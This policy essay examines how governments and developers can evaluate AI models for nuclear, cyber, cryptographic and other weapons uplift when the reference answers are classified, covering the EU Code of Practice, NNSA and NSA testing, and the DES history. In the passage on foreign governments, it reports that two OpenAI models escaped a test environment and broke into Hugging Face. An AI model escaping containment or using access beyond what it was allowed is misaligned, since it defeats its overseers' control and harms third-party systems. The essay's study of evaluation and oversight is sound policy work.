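An independent answer key is valuable because two laboratories can compare conclusions without comparing answers. Suppose each laboratory has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Both will clear it only 4 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but could do so up to 20 percent of the time if they rely on the same faulty data. Because Britain has had decades of exchanges with the United States, a British verdict may add less to an American one than a French verdict would.

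States without nuclear weapons have no reference standard for detailed weapon design, but some have secret knowledge about making nuclear material. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have enrichment plants, and the SILEX laser enrichment method came from Australia. Specialists from these countries could judge many answers about enrichment that an ordinary physicist could not.

Every state can test AI models on the subjects that don't depend on weapons secrets. A country that worries mainly about a terrorist with a stolen radioactive medical source can do most of the testing it needs at home.

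### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union has the most detailed public rules on what developers must show a foreign regulator about nuclear risk. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act.

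The Code's safety chapter treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable levels of ability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Because nuclear risk shares a category with three other kinds, it is unclear whether a company needs separate levels for it.

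The Code does not require the people who run the tests to have security clearances. Its examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field. It lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among the acceptable methods, presumably meaning tests that use unclassified questions in place of classified ones. OpenAI's nuclear question sets seem to qualify. The drafters evidently expected developers to assess nuclear risk without always having the classified answers.

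Signatories must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. They don't have to if the model is no more dangerous than one already judged safe, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. A signatory that fails to find an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

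The NNSA might count as an external evaluator, since it has the expertise and doesn't depend on AI companies for money. But the Code also rules out "operational" dependence on the developer, and NNSA laboratories have used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in their own work.

### The AI Office's powers in December 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the duties cover nuclear and radiological incidents.

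The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. It asked extra questions of developers whose models may pose systemic risks, Mätzler reported on December 2 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Its staff is small for the job. The unit had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030, as reported in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

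The office has hired a group led by the research nonprofit FAR.AI to help it assess nuclear and other weapons risks. The group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models over three years, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). One subcontractor, Nemesys Insights, worked on Amazon's test of nuclear smuggling and radiological attacks. The office could repeat that test's method on other companies' models without graders who hold security clearances.

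In its notice to bidders, *Artificial intelligence act technical assistance*, the European Commission also requested evaluation tools that would be "private to the Commission". Europe may therefore end up with secret tests of its own. The Commission would keep them secret mainly to stop developers from training their models on the questions, and it could show them to any reviewer it trusted.

### What a developer could show the AI Office

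Suppose an American developer's only evidence on nuclear weapons is a classified test by the NNSA. Before releasing a model in Europe, a signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks. The table compares some of what the report must contain with what the developer could supply.

| The Code requires | The developer could supply |
|---|---|
| All relevant results, with the tasks and scoring methods | The NNSA's summary, if the agency agreed |
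| At least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test | Nothing on secret subjects |
| How the testers got the best performance from the model | Only what the NNSA had told it |
| The access and resources given to outside evaluators | The model version and help that the company had provided |
| Any available reports by outside evaluators | Only what confidentiality allowed |
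| The reasons for judging the risk acceptable | Its own argument, based on evidence it had not seen |

The Code lets signatories black out parts of the report when national security laws require it. An American company can therefore withhold Restricted Data without breaking its commitments. Anthropic would have little to black out, since it has only the NNSA's summary. It is less clear how far the exception would protect a developer that hasn't signed the Code and receives a demand under the Act.

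The minimum sample would reveal little even without secrecy. If 10 of a model's 100 answers were dangerous, a random sample of five would miss all of them 58 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but the developer would have no sample to send from a classified test.

Under the Code, tests should also be reproducible. A company can demonstrate this through an independent review, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data and methods. Only an independent review is realistic for a classified test, and the reviewers would need American clearances.

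A developer in this position should run a second test based on open literature and send the AI Office the whole test. This test would not cover detailed weapon design, weapon simulation or parts of enrichment. For those, the developer could report the NNSA's conclusion and assume a larger margin of error, as the Code requires when evidence is uncertain.

The AI Office could not simply get the missing data from the United States. The US rules on sharing weapons data refer to "another nation" or, for joint defence, a regional defence organisation to which the United States belongs, and the European Union is neither. France, an EU member, has its own weapons data but has made the same treaty promise not to help other states acquire weapons.

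French specialists could still run a classified test for Europe and report only the conclusion. The Code allows evaluators to work with a model on their own premises, and signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions without permission. The other 26 EU members would have to trust France's conclusion, but they could compare it with that of the United States.

### Closed and open-weight models

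A foreign weapons laboratory can't safely test a closed model over the internet, because its questions would go to the developer's computers and could reveal the laboratory's secrets. The public version would also refuse many of the questions. For a proper test, the developer would have to provide a version with fewer safeguards and let the laboratory run it in a secure facility.

Any government can download the weights of an open-weight model, move them to a secure facility and question the model there. The developer doesn't have to agree or know about it. The testers can also retrain the model so that it stops refusing to answer, and governments that distrust each other can test identical copies.

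In 2025 the US government's CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared their performance, cost and security with those of American models but did not measure nuclear uplift. The NNSA could run a classified test on the same weights in its own laboratories, and a Chinese weapons laboratory could do the same with an American open-weight model.

Testing a foreign model is easier than getting it fixed. American officials could hardly tell a Chinese company which of its model's answers on weapon design were correct. They could give a general warning, but the company might suspect a commercial motive. Even if it fixed the model, users would keep the copies they had already downloaded. The Chinese government has its own weapons data to check the answers against, so it would be better able to confirm the problem and order changes to later versions.

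### Joint and international testing

Governments have tested AI models together, but the published tests have concentrated on dangers other than nuclear and radiological weapons. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested the safeguards of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. In July 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a joint test of AI agents that covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity.

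Evaluators already work across borders in biology. SecureBio, a member of the FAR.AI group, says it is developing biological tests for the European Commission and previously had a contract with CAISI (SecureBio, 2026). An American contractor with Restricted Data could not serve both governments on weapon design.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has no authority to inspect AI models, because its inspection agreements cover nuclear material and facilities. But its inspectors know how they detect hidden production and diverted material, so they could advise on whether a model's suggestions for evading detection would work. The United States doesn't control that knowledge, though much of it is confidential.

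Talks between the United States and China on AI could also cover uplift, which their best-known understanding on AI and nuclear weapons does not address. In that understanding, reached in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use the weapons. Neither country would benefit if a chatbot helped a terrorist group or a new nuclear state, and each could warn the other about a particular model without sharing test questions.

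### Is one government's word enough?

The best argument for relying on the United States is that wider checking could spread weapons knowledge. Every additional country with the answer key could leak it, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty exists partly to prevent countries from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. The United States also has a strong interest in accurate tests, since it would be a likely target of any new nuclear-armed enemy. And if the NNSA's tests lead a developer to improve its safeguards, users and governments everywhere benefit without seeing the results.

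But American officials have other interests. They want American AI companies to succeed abroad, and their own laboratories use the companies' products. They are also legally required to protect US security, which may lead them to rank dangers differently than a European or Asian government would. Most of the world would find it hard to detect a false reassurance from them.

Foreign governments also can't count on being told about problems. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. If a model failed a test for nuclear weapons risk, Europe might not hear about it at all, since both the company and its government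 would have reasons to keep quiet.

Most countries have no better option than to trust a nuclear-armed state to test whether AI models help with detailed weapon design, and a second opinion from Britain or France would make that trust more reasonable. They can do their own tests for help with radiological devices or smuggling, so they have much less reason to accept an American verdict on those. At a minimum, the United States could tell other governments which models it has tested and when, because that would reveal nothing about how to build a weapon.

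## Where else the answers are secret

At least one American agency besides the NNSA judges AI models against a secret standard. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified benchmark for hacking ability. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but withheld the details after consulting the government.

The nuclear argument does not fully apply to the other fields in the table, because none of them fully meets all three of its conditions. Many of the correct answers must be secret, outsiders must be unable to settle a doubtful answer by trying it or proving it, and the law must make some knowledge secret even when private citizens produce it.

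| Field | Are the correct answers secret? | Can an outsider check an output? | Does the law make private discoveries secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for detailed design, weapon simulation and parts of enrichment | Only the theory | Yes, under the born-secret rule |
| Hacking | Rarely, apart from flaws that governments keep to themselves | Usually, by running the attack on a copy of the target | No |
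| Cryptography | Sometimes, when governments know unpublished attacks | Yes, if the attack is cheap enough to run or someone can prove that it works | No, apart from occasional secrecy orders on patents |
| Biology | Mostly not, apart from some government weapons and defence research | Many of the steps, in a suitable laboratory | No |
| Chemistry | Mostly not, apart from some government weapons and defence research | Ordinary reactions, but not banned weapons | No |
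| Conventional weapons | Yes, for the measured performance of real equipment | Partly, by simulation or with civilian equipment | No, but export controls limit who may receive them |

### A classified benchmark for hacking

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop the hacking benchmark. A model that crosses the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

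The order also set up a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can help choose those partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the government had completed the framework by its deadline.

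Developers can't refuse the label, even if they decline to take part. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA applies it through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". His objection matters most for models already on the market, because the agency would normally need the developer's help to test an unreleased one. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* also criticises the classified benchmark.

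Mingyan Liu, whose article for the Federation of American Scientists proposed review by federally funded research centres, also points out that the order has no public criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. That status brings early access to the most capable models. Liu wants NIST to publish criteria based on what each organisation does. These would reveal nothing about how to break into a computer, so the case for keeping them secret is weak.

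The system may be less voluntary than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, though the order states that its section on testing does not authorise mandatory licensing. He doesn't name the models or his sources, so outsiders can't tell whether officials gave orders or developers followed advice.

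### What running an exploit can settle

Testers can score most hacking tasks without secret data. To check an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program, a tester installs the program on an isolated computer, hides a random string of characters in a protected file and lets the model attack. If the model returns the string, the attack worked, and a student can confirm that as reliably as the NSA can.

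The benchmark's secrecy is useful for other reasons. A developer that knew the threshold could try to keep a model's score just below it. Foreign hackers could learn from a list of the systems used in the tests which ones worried American officials. If the tasks included unfixed flaws, publishing them would help attackers directly. These are good reasons to hide the threshold and the targets, but they don't imply that people without clearances would mark the answers wrongly.

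Cleared testers do have an advantage in noticing what a model has missed. Suppose the NSA privately knows of 40 flaws in a program. A model finds 30 flaws, 12 of which are on the agency's list. It has found 30 percent of the known flaws, so if those are no easier or harder to find than the rest, the program has about 100 flaws:

30 / (12/40) = 100

An outsider would see 30 working attacks and not know that the model had missed about 70 flaws. Outsiders can get a similar estimate by planting flaws themselves or by using flaws that became known after the model's training ended. They would struggle only with systems they can't copy, such as military networks or a particular power station's controls.

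Many cyber secrets also expire. Once a company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, the flaw is of little use to an attacker. The NSA could therefore publish old test questions every year, and outside specialists could judge whether they were hard enough and whether the agency had marked the answers correctly. Nuclear testers can't do this, because the physics of a weapon doesn't change and Restricted Data has no expiry date.

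### Encryption weaknesses found with AI

In cryptography, some attacks are as easy to check as an exploit, but others would take more computation than anyone can manage. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains the difference in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on two attacks that Anthropic published openly in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers found them with a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

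One attack was on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. It roughly halved HAWK's security in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so a drop from 128 bits to 64, for example, would cut the work from about 3 × 10³⁸ steps to about 2 × 10¹⁹. Nobody can carry out the attack on full-strength HAWK, but the attack code broke a deliberately weakened version in a few hours. Anyone could check the result by running the code and seeing whether it recovered the secret key.

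The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. It would take about 2⁸⁹ operations, or about 20 million years on a machine that performs a trillion a second, so cryptographers have to check the attack on paper. A computer can verify a formal proof, but Green points out that human experts may still need to confirm that it proves the right statement.

Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less about the weaknesses they disclosed in December. US officials were the first to mention them, on December 2, when the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that the discoveries were no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The same day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in its own notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption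 Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Both descriptions could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate. But the NSA did not name the affected systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), so readers could not tell how worried to be. The warnings caused confusion, and experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

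On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and chose not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

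Outsiders have one piece of indirect evidence, which is that both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. They probably wouldn't take on that expense if they considered the danger remote.

VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and that the administration asked them to pause the work. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause. The two accounts may not conflict, because the request could have come from another part of the administration.

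### Who held the secret

Private researchers made these discoveries and the government learned of them from the companies, which reverses the usual roles in testing AI for nuclear risk. People outside government could clearly judge the mathematics too, although officials may know better which military and diplomatic systems depend on it.

The law also differs, because Congress has never passed a born-secret rule for cryptography. Landau (2000) recounts that the NSA once considered seeking legislation for new powers if researchers did not exercise "prior restraint" over their own papers. The government can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and in 1978 it did this to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. It lifted the order within months, after protests. The rule doesn't affect researchers who don't apply for a patent.

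The companies could prove part of their case without publishing the method. Outside cryptographers could set a puzzle that is currently too hard to solve but much easier than breaking a real system, such as recovering a shortened key. Anyone could check a company's answer in seconds. A correct key would show that the attack worked at that size, but cryptographers would still need the method to estimate how much computation an attack on full-length keys would take.

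A successful demonstration would also show rival codebreakers where to look for weaknesses. The announcements have already done this to some extent, because readers can guess that the weaknesses are in the older methods that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. The joint statement did not specify whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures was affected. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 after the statement and soon fell back.

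Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing such discoveries but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But two competing laboratories found weaknesses separately within months, which supports her argument.

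### What the designers of DES knew

An older dispute about secret cryptography is now settled, so we can see how well outsiders judged without the secret data. IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, with technical advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The government published the entire cipher, but the designers' reasons for its details stayed secret. Many people suspected the designers had hidden a weakness in it.

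Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and IBM's other designers had known by 1974 about a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their design rules secret because publishing them would have exposed the attack, which also worked on many other ciphers.

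DES repeatedly combines parts of the message with parts of the secret key, using an operation called exclusive-or (⊕), and looks up the results in tables. Suppose an attacker has two messages, *a* and *b*, encrypted with the same unknown key, *k*. The key drops out of the difference between them:

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore doesn't need the key to know what difference enters a table. If the table turns that difference into one output difference unusually often, the attacker can predict how the difference will travel through the cipher. A correct prediction gives clues about the key.

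If a table produced every output difference equally often, each one would come from 2 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs. IBM's designers allowed no more than 8 of the 32, or one in four. They also arranged the tables so that a difference would pass through an average of at least 1.6 of them in each round of encryption, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If the tables behave independently, the attacker's prediction will be right for at most one pair of messages in about 275 billion (4¹⁹).

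Two Israeli researchers, Biham and Shamir, later rediscovered the attack. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993) showed that breaking DES this way would require encryptions of about 140 trillion messages chosen by the attacker, which is hardly practical. They also found that almost any change to DES's structure made it much weaker, so a suspicious outsider who "repaired" it by replacing its tables could easily have weakened the cipher.

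Designers who didn't know about the attack had already made mistakes of this kind. Published descriptions presented FEAL, a newer cipher, as better than DES in several respects. By the time Biham and Shamir wrote, researchers could break FEAL's first version with five known messages and attack its strengthened successor with about 33,000. An expert who relied on the open literature of the late 1980s could reasonably have preferred FEAL to DES and been badly wrong.

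### Where the outsiders were right

The critics of DES were right about its short key. A 56-bit key has about 7 × 10¹⁶ possible values. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman needed only arithmetic and a reasonable guess about the price of chips to estimate that a $20 million machine could test a trillion keys a second and get through all of them in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a $250,000 machine to find a DES key in a few days, as Bruce Schneier recalls in *We Owe Much to DES*.

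Researchers without secret access also caught up with what the designers knew about the tables. In 1993 the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published another attack on DES, and in 1994 he improved it to need fewer messages than Biham and Shamir's. It is hard to say whether he had gone beyond what the designers secretly knew, because Coppersmith refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had known.

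Outsiders could catch up because they had the complete cipher and could experiment on it. According to a passage in NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, DES did "more to galvanize the field of cryptanalysis than anything else". Researchers could start with an easier version. Biham and Shamir broke the cipher with eight rounds instead of 16 in two minutes on a personal computer, and they could improve the method from there.

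DES therefore supports the nuclear argument on one point, that able outsiders can misjudge a design when they don't know the secret reason for it, and may not realise that anything is missing. But private physicists can't use the remedy that worked for DES, because they can't practise on a series of gradually more powerful nuclear explosions. Even in cryptography, outsiders took about 15 years to rediscover the attack, and a developer can't wait that long to find out whether its testers marked a model's answers correctly.

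### Biology and chemistry

Most experts in biology and chemistry work in universities, hospitals and companies, and no law makes their discoveries secret from the start. In 1985 President Reagan made it general policy to keep federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to use classification where national security required control.

A dispute over bird flu showed how limited the US government's other powers were. In 2011 a government advisory board recommended that two journals leave out details of experiments on a modified virus, but it could not require them to. The board later changed its advice, and the journals published both studies in 2012. The Dutch government had more power, and required one of the research teams to get an export licence before sending its paper abroad.

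Some government tests of AI in biology are nevertheless unpublished. CAISI, the civilian testing body, spent a week red-teaming Claude Opus 4.6 for biological risk, but the detailed test is not public. Anthropic's system card for the model describes the exercise in less than a page.

The nuclear argument can't justify this secrecy, because CAISI isn't the only group with the correct answers. Other virologists could write their own questions, test the same model and compare their conclusions with CAISI's. CAISI may have other good reasons to withhold the model's answers but, like the NNSA, it could still describe its testers and methods.

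Judging a model's risk is not easy even when the relevant expertise is openly available. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6, including some without safeguards, and based its assessment on the highest score from any of them. It concluded that the model had not crossed its most serious thresholds for weapons and automated research, but warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". One reason was that the model was approaching or exceeding the limits of the tests, a problem that a security clearance would not solve.

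The nuclear argument applies better to the last stages of making a biological or chemical weapon. The United States had an offensive biological weapons programme until 1969 and finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023. Scientists in such programmes studied production and dispersal in ways that treaties now forbid, and some of their records remain classified. A specialist with clearance might be able to check a model's answer against those records. An outsider could check the underlying science but could not lawfully test the answer by making and releasing a weapon.

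Even there, secrecy covers less than it does for nuclear weapons. A chemist who independently reaches the same conclusion as an old government report does not automatically create a classified document. The chemist may have good reason not to publish the conclusion, and could break other laws by acting on it, but can usually discuss a model's answer in private with another qualified chemist, so two specialists without clearances can check each other's marking.

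### Stealth, missile guidance and submarine detection

Governments rarely reveal the measured performance of conventional weapons, such as how strongly a stealth aircraft reflects radar, how well a missile resists jamming or how much noise a submarine makes at a particular speed. The theory is much more open. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published work on how waves scatter from edges, and engineers at Lockheed later used it to design America's first stealth aircraft.

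An uncleared engineer could use the same theory to judge whether a shape suggested by a model would scatter radar waves away from the receiver. Judging a claim about a particular aircraft would be much harder, because its coatings, joints and engine openings also affect how it scatters radar. An oceanographer could test a model's detection program on recordings of merchant ships but would not know whether the program could pick out a modern submarine, because only a navy has recordings of its quietest vessels.

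Several players of *War Thunder*, an online combat game, have posted restricted military documents on its forum to win arguments about how a tank or aircraft should perform. They wanted a better reference standard than the open literature. The game's developer removes such documents and does not use them, much as a cleared nuclear expert must avoid confirming a leaked secret.

The born-secret rule covers only nuclear data, so a missile design that an engineer produces independently is not automatically classified. But the International Traffic in Arms Regulations can apply to it immediately. They restrict technical data on military equipment, whoever produced it, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. The regulations exempt information already in the public domain and general principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

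These export controls could limit AI testing even when nobody involved has seen a classified document. Showing controlled data to a foreign employee can count as an export, even inside the United States. A developer might therefore have to exclude some of its best staff from a test, or get a licence before sending a model's answers to an evaluator abroad. Since 2024 an exemption has allowed approved organisations in Britain and Australia to receive many, but not all, kinds of American military technology without a licence. It is also unclear when a chatbot's new combination of public facts becomes controlled data.

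The controls depend mainly on nationality and immigration status, whereas access to Restricted Data depends on a clearance and a need to know. A private American company could therefore have uncleared engineers mark a model's work on missile guidance, and could keep the answers and scores. It would need the government's help to compare the answers with classified measurements of a real missile, but not to find out whether a model could help an armed group adapt a commercial drone, because engineers can test navigation and control safely with civilian equipment.
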